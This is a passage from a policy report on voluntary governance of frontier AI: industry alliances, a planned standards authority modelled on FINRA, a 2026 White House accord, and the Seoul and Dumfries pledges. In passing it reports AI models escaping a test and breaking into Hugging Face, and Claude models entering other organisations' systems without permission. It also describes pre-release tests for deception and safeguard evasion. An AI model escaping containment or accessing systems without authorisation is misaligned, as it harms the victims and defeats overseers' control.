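Another industry group, the AI Alliance, has a free community branch that expects members to work on at least one project. It also has a separate trade association, whose invited "Anchor" members pay $75,000 for a steering seat.

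On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders include Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face and IBM. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes the alliance's mission as giving defenders of computer systems open frontier tools that they can trust and control. Hugging Face had recently needed such a tool when the safeguards on closed models blocked it from analysing an attack on its systems, and it used an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker was one of its models, which had escaped from a test. The alliance does not appear to have published a charter, fees or membership rules, so its founders have no visible obligations and have so far contributed their names and perhaps some engineering work.

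### Whether separate technical votes protect independence

The usual argument for these foundations is that they are neutral. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues that a large vendor acting alone would probably have written a framework to suit itself, whereas the Linux Foundation lets rivals work together without one company controlling the outcome.

CoSAI's rules make it hard for one company to take over. Google would have to persuade dozens of other sponsors, each with an equal vote, and OASIS requires a public record of every meeting's decisions. But a rule that stops Google from dominating Microsoft does little when both companies want the same thing. Developers all save money if security guidance requires little of them, and a board made up almost entirely of sponsors has no strong reason to require more.

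CoSAI's separate technical committee would help if it were independent of that board, but it isn't. Premier and founding sponsors each choose a representative on the committee, and the board appoints the non-sponsor members and can remove the chairs. Under the OASIS Open handbook, board members also "develop and manage the overall technical agenda". The committee can refuse to approve a weak document, but it can't release a strong one that the sponsors dislike.

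Appia's membership offers somewhat better protection because its members have different interests. Four of the original 13 supply models, platforms or chips, and they may prefer criteria that are easy to meet. Six others, including Mastercard and Siemens, use AI in their own industries and would suffer if a supplier's model failed. One insures AI systems, and two assess them. If the companies that depend on AI hold enough steering seats, they could insist on demanding criteria. Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, though the board's name suggests only an advisory role.

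CoSAI's dues pay for administration, legal support, events and publicity, and the OASIS employees who do much of this work do not report to any one sponsor, so their salaries are a smaller problem than they might seem. Most of the people who write the guidance, however, are volunteers paid by their own employers. According to CoSAI, employees of Google and Cisco chair its board. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) reports that the technical committee elected its leaders from IBM and Anthropic. OpenAPI's stricter rule would not remove this influence, because a company that can spare ten engineers will contribute more text than a university that can spare one, whether or not the company pays dues.

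Public money does not guarantee a stable purpose either. Nobody can buy a board seat in the NIST consortium, but NIST warns that its activities may change with the government's priorities. They did change, and members had to sign the amendment or, presumably, leave. CoSAI's sponsors have less freedom to change its purpose, because OASIS's rules let them clarify or narrow the binding scope of their charter but never widen it. This protects contributors from ending up in a different project from the one they joined, but it also means that CoSAI cannot later take on the malware problem that its founders left out.

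CoSAI could easily become more independent by letting contributors elect the non-sponsor members of its technical committee. Sponsors would still be free to ignore CoSAI's guidance in their own products, and the existing penalties do not address this. A member of the technical committee loses its vote after missing two meetings in a row without notice, and can lose its seat for breaking the code of conduct. OASIS can expel a sponsor that does not pay, and the Linux Foundation's *Good Standing Policy* (2017) puts a member's privileges at risk if its fees are more than 75 days overdue. OASIS can also end a membership "for cause", but its agreement does not list selling an insecure AI system as a cause.

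## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a self-regulatory organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write common safety rules for the companies building the most capable models. All three already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but they want the new body to have a larger role in testing and enforcement. It does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and most public information about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

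### From an essay to a working group

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and then chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier models that would work under federal oversight and get most of its money from industry. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

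The body would choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". Developers would share any model that reached those scores with the body up to 30 days before release. Experts would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get around its safeguards. Developers would advise on the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could tune a model to pass. Sharing would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

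Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold most of the board seats and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The developers also had a commercial reason to want a fixed procedure. In June, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

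Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. By August, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan under which outsiders would test frontier models before release and a single body would set the standards. The three disagreed about how much power Washington should hold, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

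The White House took up the idea quickly. In mid-August, officials described a regulator of this kind to President Trump and, separately, to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it soon ran into trouble. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. On the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, points to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since officials may have lost enthusiasm because the companies objected.

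David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead wanted voluntary labels like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings, and compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for approval, according to 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that the White House was therefore choosing between two kinds of self-regulation. Constantin also describes a pattern of proposals for binding review becoming voluntary after companies contacted the administration.

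The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to 李. As a result, the planned body would no longer be federally supervised.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, and that talks had been under way since July. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had already written that OpenAI would help build voluntary standards "with or without government support", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the talks. The authority's name and its target date, the end of 2026 or early 2027, come from The Information's anonymous sources.

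A working group has discussed possible leaders for the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The group had not approached everyone on its list. Politically prominent leaders from both parties might help the authority win government backing later.

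### What the authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises.

The last of these could be the most useful, though it sounds modest. If the authority defined adequate protection of model weights, for example, researchers such as Wang and colleagues would not need to write their own indicators. They could check a company against a standard that the company had helped to write. A developer would also find it harder to claim success by choosing its own definition afterwards.

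Rules for reporting incidents would have to settle what a developer reports, how soon and to whom. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI had the best information about the harm, but Hugging Face needed it most urgently. A report sent only to the authority would help other developers learn from the mistake, but the information might reach the victim too late.

Auditors may start work before the authority can accredit them. Companies that signed the September accord with the White House, including Meta and Nvidia, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Accreditation could later exclude auditors who lack the skill to examine a frontier model. It would do less about developers choosing their own auditors, unless the authority also assigned auditors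 to companies or limited how long an auditor could work for the same company.

The working group has not decided whether the authority will test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of the group think it may lack the resources for increasingly complicated tests. They want to supplement the center's tests, and it is unclear how the two bodies would divide the work.

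An authority that only writes standards could manage with a small staff and modest fees, but one that runs large-scale tests needs expensive experts and a great deal of computing power. Much of that computing power belongs to the companies it would be testing or to their investors. Hassabis expected the cost to be "substantial". The three companies have not announced who will pay, whether in-kind contributions will count, or what contributors will get in return.

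They also have not explained how a company becomes a member or what happens if it breaks the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that design choices like these will determine whether such a regulator is effective.

### How FINRA compels its members

The companies say the planned authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and 630,000 of their representatives. Member firms pay for FINRA through fees, and some have representatives on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews changes to its rules, according to 张.

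FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. If a broker refuses to hand over records, FINRA can fine it, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion ends most of its business. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

If an AI developer refused to let an accredited auditor see its records, the planned authority could criticise the company in public and, presumably, expel it. The developer could still sell its model. It might lose a few customers who insist on certified suppliers, or pay more for insurance, but only if those customers and insurers took the authority's standards seriously.

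| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining or taking part | Compulsory for brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass tests to enter the US market | Terms undecided; no law requires it |
| Funding | Fees from member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No access to the US market for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | Not set out |
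| Government above it | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Review before sale | Rare | Up to 30 days before release | Support for outside testing; its own tests undecided |

The authority could create some of these powers by contract. Members might agree in advance to pay a fixed sum for each breach, leave a deposit, or give up the right to call their models certified. These terms would be effective against a member that wanted to stay, but a company facing a large penalty could resign instead, unless the contract kept it liable for breaches it committed as a member.

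Even FINRA is a weak precedent for the most important task, testing models before release. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out that FINRA has little to do with approving investment products before firms sell them. Its experience is helpful on incident reports, inspections and discipline. The certification of aircraft or medicines is a closer comparison for pre-release testing, and in both cases a government agency makes the decision.

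Hassabis's original plan would eventually have made testing compulsory, because the United States would have closed its market to frontier models that had not passed. The three companies cannot take that step themselves, but Congress might. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are drafting a bill that would let the commerce secretary subject new models to safety tests before release, and OpenAI supports it. If the bill passed, the Commerce Department could in principle supervise the authority much as the SEC supervises FINRA.

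In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers would be rewarded for it with protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Losing that protection along with a certificate would be a stronger penalty than any the planned authority can threaten. But some victims could no longer sue the developer, which is reasonable only if certification prevents a good deal of harm, and developers with a choice of certifiers will be tempted to pick the most lenient. Ball's plan would also need legislation, so the three companies could not adopt it alone.

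Government supervision has risks too. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. Zuckerberg's phone call with Trump in August somewhat supports this worry. According to one person who knew about the conversation, Zuckerberg urged Trump to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach, and did not ask him to drop the regulator. A supervised body run by such appointees could be weaker than a voluntary one with independent experts, although a voluntary body still has no way to deal with a developer that ignores it.

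### Companies that might support the authority without submitting models

Meta has the clearest reasons to stay out. A White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the proposed regulator during the August call, and in an essay that month he argued that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. Hassabis's review could last about that long. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, will probably not be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

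Nvidia's position is similar. The Straits Times reported that Huang called the predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science". Nvidia could still supply chips to an authority that needed computing power for its tests, without agreeing with the case for testing.

Leaders of other companies have praised the proposal, but their endorsements did not commit any company to submit a model. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called Hassabis's essay "an important piece", and Elon Musk called the plan "thoughtful" and a good starting point for discussion. A month later, Sacks said Musk backed the film-ratings approach. Musk did not reply when reporters asked about it.

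The benchmark threshold could let a company sponsor the authority indefinitely without being bound by its rules. A cloud company or chipmaker whose own models fell just short of the frontier could fund the authority and appear on its list of supporters without submitting any models for testing. If its contribution also bought a seat on the board, it could vote on the authority's decisions, including which benchmarks determine when its own models need testing.

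The authority could prevent this by letting only companies with frontier models vote on the threshold, but the current leaders would then decide which of their rivals had to be tested. It would be better to let independent experts decide. Hassabis's board, which would have an independent majority, would allow that as long as the companies did not choose all of the experts. People who understand frontier models well enough to judge them often have ties to the developers. Paul Christiano, one candidate for scientific adviser, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The authority would therefore need strict rules on who takes part in which decision.

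Open models make testing before release more important. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards or switch the model off after someone finds a danger, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Hassabis would therefore apply the same tests to open and closed models, whatever their country of origin.

TechCentral identifies Chinese developers as the clearest gap in his plan, because he does not explain how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek submit their models. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI rather than technical barriers. Even under the compulsory version of the plan, the United States could hardly stop people elsewhere from downloading a Chinese model's weights, though it could stop the developer from selling the model to American businesses.

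### Whether the rules would protect the companies that write them

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. In line with that position, Cohere later joined OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments in a November call for companies to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, one of the three companies planning the authority, did not sign.

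Rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. A month's delay and a compliance team cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little. If the authority based its standards on what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do, those companies would already comply, while a newcomer would have to rebuild its procedures. Open-model developers also worry that they will have no place in the group that writes the rules.

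Hassabis's main reply is that models below the frontier would be exempt, including those from start-ups and universities. He also proposed seats for open-source representatives and said that any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model. These provisions would spare small companies the cost of testing, but they would not help a start-up that had just caught up with the leaders, when it would threaten them most. Buyers might also demand certification from exempt companies because it was the best-known sign of a safe model.

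Lehane responds that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory safeguards and democratic oversight. OpenAI's support for federal testing bills makes this more believable. But a legislature short of expertise may copy existing standards, so the companies that write the voluntary standards could end up writing much of the law.

Some critics fear instead that the rules will be too weak. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry without solving the underlying problem. This criticism is compatible with Gomez's, because a standard can be easy for the three founders to meet, expensive for everyone else and still too low to prevent a disaster. The authority could partly answer both complaints by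 publishing its draft tests and letting outside researchers challenge them before it adopts them.

### How much coordination antitrust law allows

Amodei has asked the US government to consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Lehane says that OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google do not need one, and compares them to airlines cooperating on safety. They may have different activities in mind. Amodei wants the industry to slow the development of its best models, whereas the talks appear to concern safety measures rather than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

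The authority's tasks carry different amounts of antitrust risk. A common form for reporting incidents is fairly safe because it doesn't restrict anyone's output. Accrediting auditors is also fairly safe if any competent firm can apply. Barring members from releasing a model until it passes a test is riskier, because rivals would be agreeing on when each of them can sell. The authority could lower that risk by leaving the tests to an independent auditor, as Felstead's analysis suggests. Coordinating a slowdown would be the riskiest task.

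FINRA can do more because the SEC oversees it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court had ruled against the exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to two outside brokers without notice, reasons or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision in that case. An AI standards authority without government oversight looks more like the exchange in *Silver*. If it expelled a developer, it would be wise to give reasons and allow an appeal, but it might still be sued.

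The Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. The exemption would help with incident reporting and the warnings that Forum members already exchange. As described, it covers sharing information but not agreements to delay a release, so the authority would need either a broader law or a government order before it could safely coordinate the slowdown Hassabis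 had in mind.

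## The White House joint commitment and other signed pledges

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning their standards authority when they signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump posted it online on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

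Several other executives attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among them. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum. It is unclear whether anyone asked either company to sign.

### The four layers

The signatories start from the premise that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They then list four layers of controls and audits, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reproduces almost in full:

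1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
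4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' worries about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In such a case, the accord calls for an internal team to check the controls that employees are worried about and for the board committee to make sure that someone fixes them. But the accord's four layers do not expressly give either body the power to stop a test or delay a release.

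Most of the wording concerns procedure. The auditor must check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the developer decides how they are intended to operate. A developer could therefore pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

The clause on hacking is stricter because it describes a result. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Another such incident would break the promise on a plain reading, however good the company's procedures were, but nobody is responsible for declaring a breach.

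The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The accord leaves open who will chair these meetings and how the companies will settle disagreements. These disagreements could be serious, since Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a federal regulator only weeks earlier.

### What the president's signature adds

The accord places duties only on the companies. The government does not promise to test models, pay for audits or punish anyone. The accord allows for later legislation but does not commit anyone to propose it.

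On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. He has also spoken of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming its members or explaining what it would do.

House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), which is more accurate than the president's comparison to a constitution. A president cannot turn a company's promise into a legal duty by adding his signature. His signature also does not protect the companies' meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of price-fixing did not give oil companies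 immunity.

The signature does make it politically riskier for a developer to break the promise. The export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June showed how much trouble the administration can make for a developer. But the risk only matters if the president minds a breach, and he told reporters that he already saw "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for someone to come in and get into such complex models, although the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

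The companies may benefit more from the signed commitment than the public does. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Johnson said that advances in the technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. A company that wants to resist a stricter law can now point to controls the president has endorsed.

### What Nvidia took on

The accord's four layers start with "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that have to do the work, but in the closing sentence all the signatories commit themselves to the controls.

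Nvidia trains its own models, the Nemotron family. If these fall short of the frontier, the first sentence would exempt them, but the last might not. The Standard reported that Nvidia and the other signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, although the accord's text sets no date.

On either reading, Nvidia promised nothing about its main business. It can still sell chips to a developer that has no auditor or board committee and has a record of escaped agents. Huang's public position is consistent with this. When King Charles III gathered AI executives in Scotland in September, Huang argued that safe deployment should be each company's responsibility rather than a matter for a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). Days later he told Ezra Klein that if the labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the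 labs down".

Nvidia lent its name to the accord and gained a place in the meetings that will set standards for its customers. It is a sponsor, but the accord does not bind most of what it does. Nvidia could add a penalty that the accord lacks by refusing to supply developers that fail an audit, but this would make one chip company the industry's regulator and would invite lawsuits.

### Who gets to audit, and what they can publish

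The third layer is the best test of whether the accord has any substance, because an outsider can see whether a company has hired an auditor. NDTV Profit pointed out that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and Business Standard found no common testing method. The layer's value will therefore depend on private agreements between developers and evaluators, and two developers have announced theirs.

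Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that six employees of the non-profit evaluator METR now have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. On September 12, before the White House meeting, Amodei had already promised outsiders standing access, so the accord probably contributed little to it.

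OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work.

| | The accord's third layer | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Not specified | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
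| Right to publish | Not specified | Yes, with no veto for Anthropic | Yes, independently |
| What the company can hold back | Not specified | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

Both agreements go well beyond the accord, under which the auditor reports to the board committee and need not tell the public anything. Anthropic's terms look somewhat stronger as written. Much of what an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI's power to redact could cover a lot, and even a short delay could mean a report comes out after the model does. How often the companies use these powers will matter more than the wording. Evaluators could help readers judge this by stating how much the company removed from each report.

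Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there, so a bank cannot remove them. METR's staff are there under an agreement that Anthropic could presumably decline to renew.

There are also few evaluators. METR works at both companies, which should make it easier to compare them but means that much depends on one non-profit. Apollo has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the developers' association manages. A public body would be less dependent on the industry. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British government is offering its AI Security Institute for independent evaluations, although the institute would still need the developer to give it access.

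### When a broken pledge becomes a deceptive statement

A company that breaks a pledge can also break the law if it misleads its customers about having kept it. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), to win a case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the commission must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

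It has used this power to enforce voluntary promises about privacy. American companies could once join Safe Harbor by declaring that they followed certain European data-protection principles. In 2011 the commission charged Google with breaking those principles when it launched a social network called Buzz, and Google settled. A first case of this kind usually ends in an order, with a fine if the company later violates it. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of the resulting order.

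If one of the six signatories still has no outside auditor in March 2027, but its website tells business customers that it follows the White House accord, the commission would have a fairly strong case against it. The case would be fairly strong because the claim would be specific and false, and would probably matter to customers about to give an AI agent access to their computers.

The case would be much harder without the website. A promise is not a lie just because the company later changes its mind, so the commission would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it still claimed to be keeping it after it had stopped. A promise of "robust" controls may also be too vague to be false.

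The company could also argue that a statement signed at the White House is political speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court treated those statements as commercial speech, partly because Nike had addressed them to potential customers. The parties settled before the US Supreme Court decided the question. In the text quoted by The Tribune, the accord's signatories made their statement a little easier to treat as commercial speech by writing that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Zuckerberg repeated the point in a public post the next day.

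The commission may not want to bring such a case. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. States have their own consumer-protection laws, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state does not have to show that a customer was misled, but the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for these companies.

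All these laws punish false statements rather than unsafe practices, so a developer could avoid liability for future claims by announcing that it no longer follows the accord. The laws also give its lawyers a reason to keep the next pledge vague.

### What happened after Seoul

Two years earlier, at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had signed a more demanding pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only some of them had also accepted the White House's earlier list. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The 2026 accord doesn't include thresholds or a promise to withhold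 a model.

Twelve companies published frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues assessed in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. These low scores suggest that a company could meet the deadline with a fairly thin document. They do not prove that any company broke its promise, because the criteria are stricter than anything the companies had signed.

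xAI published only a draft in February 2025. It then missed its own date in May for a final version, as a watchdog group called The Midas Project pointed out, and finished the framework in August.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its first safety document some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, under which signatories had promised to be transparent about how they tested their models. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, and no body had the authority to decide whether Google had breached it.

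The Seoul commitments carried no penalties, but they still got most of the leading developers to publish frameworks, because they set a deadline and anyone could check whether a developer had published. California's 2025 act then required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The pledge had given legislators a working model for the rule, and companies that were already publishing frameworks could hardly call the requirement impossible.

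### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, is also the loosest. It followed King Charles's September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland and confidential discussions that continued through the autumn. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the discussions, published the ten principles on December 4 (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, so the text has support from two large developers that did not sign the White House accord.

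No company formally signed the principles. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending a reception at Buckingham Palace. The principles leave even less to enforce than the accord does, because the FTC would struggle to find a promise unless a company later advertised that it followed them.

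The principles cover more ground than the accord. According to Freedom Bunker, one of them allows only people to decide whether to kill or convict someone, or to withhold care or freedom. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that people should also be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most important decisions about health, justice, education and security. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. The accord contains nothing as ambitious, but it is far easier to check whether Meta has an auditor than whether it shares the benefits of AI fairly.

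The Ditchley Foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Demis Hassabis praised the principles for looking beyond regulation to the values people want to live by, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He also wants far more money and talent for safety research, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), but the principles do not commit any company to provide either.

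The King let the project use his name and palace, but unlike Trump or Prime Minister Andy Burnham, he cannot follow up with a bill or an executive order. Burnham separately plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. One of the four aims 10 Downing Street lists for it is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and a compact would bind a developer only if governments put it into their own laws.

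### Speed without a sanction

Speed is the best argument for pledges. Six companies signed the White House accord about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress was at an impasse. By meeting regularly, the companies could also update the standards faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

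Companies find it easy to agree quickly on things they already do or have decided to do. The flexibility that lets them tighten a standard also lets them relax it when a rival is about to release a better model.

Critics want penalties. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The low scores Wang and colleagues gave for the 2023 commitments support the critics, because those commitments also carried no penalties.

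A defender of pledges could reply that ordinary law still applies. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer-access law, which the plaintiffs could bring without the accord. In future cases, a written promise to prevent hacking might help a court decide what a careful developer would have done. But lawsuits come after the harm, and compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe.

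It is harder to know whether pledges delay legislation. Trump opposed new AI laws before the accord, and Congress was already divided, so the accord may not have delayed any. After Seoul, a pledge helped advance a law in California. That pledge had a deadline and a public document. The six companies have a date for hiring their auditors, and they could also provide a public document by publishing each auditor's name and the terms on which it may report.

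## Corporate partnerships between AI developers and their investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have made mostly voluntary promises to the public, but they have binding contracts with the companies that finance them and sell them computing power. These contracts fix interest rates, payment terms and minimum purchases, in one case until 2036. The published terms contain very little about safety.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

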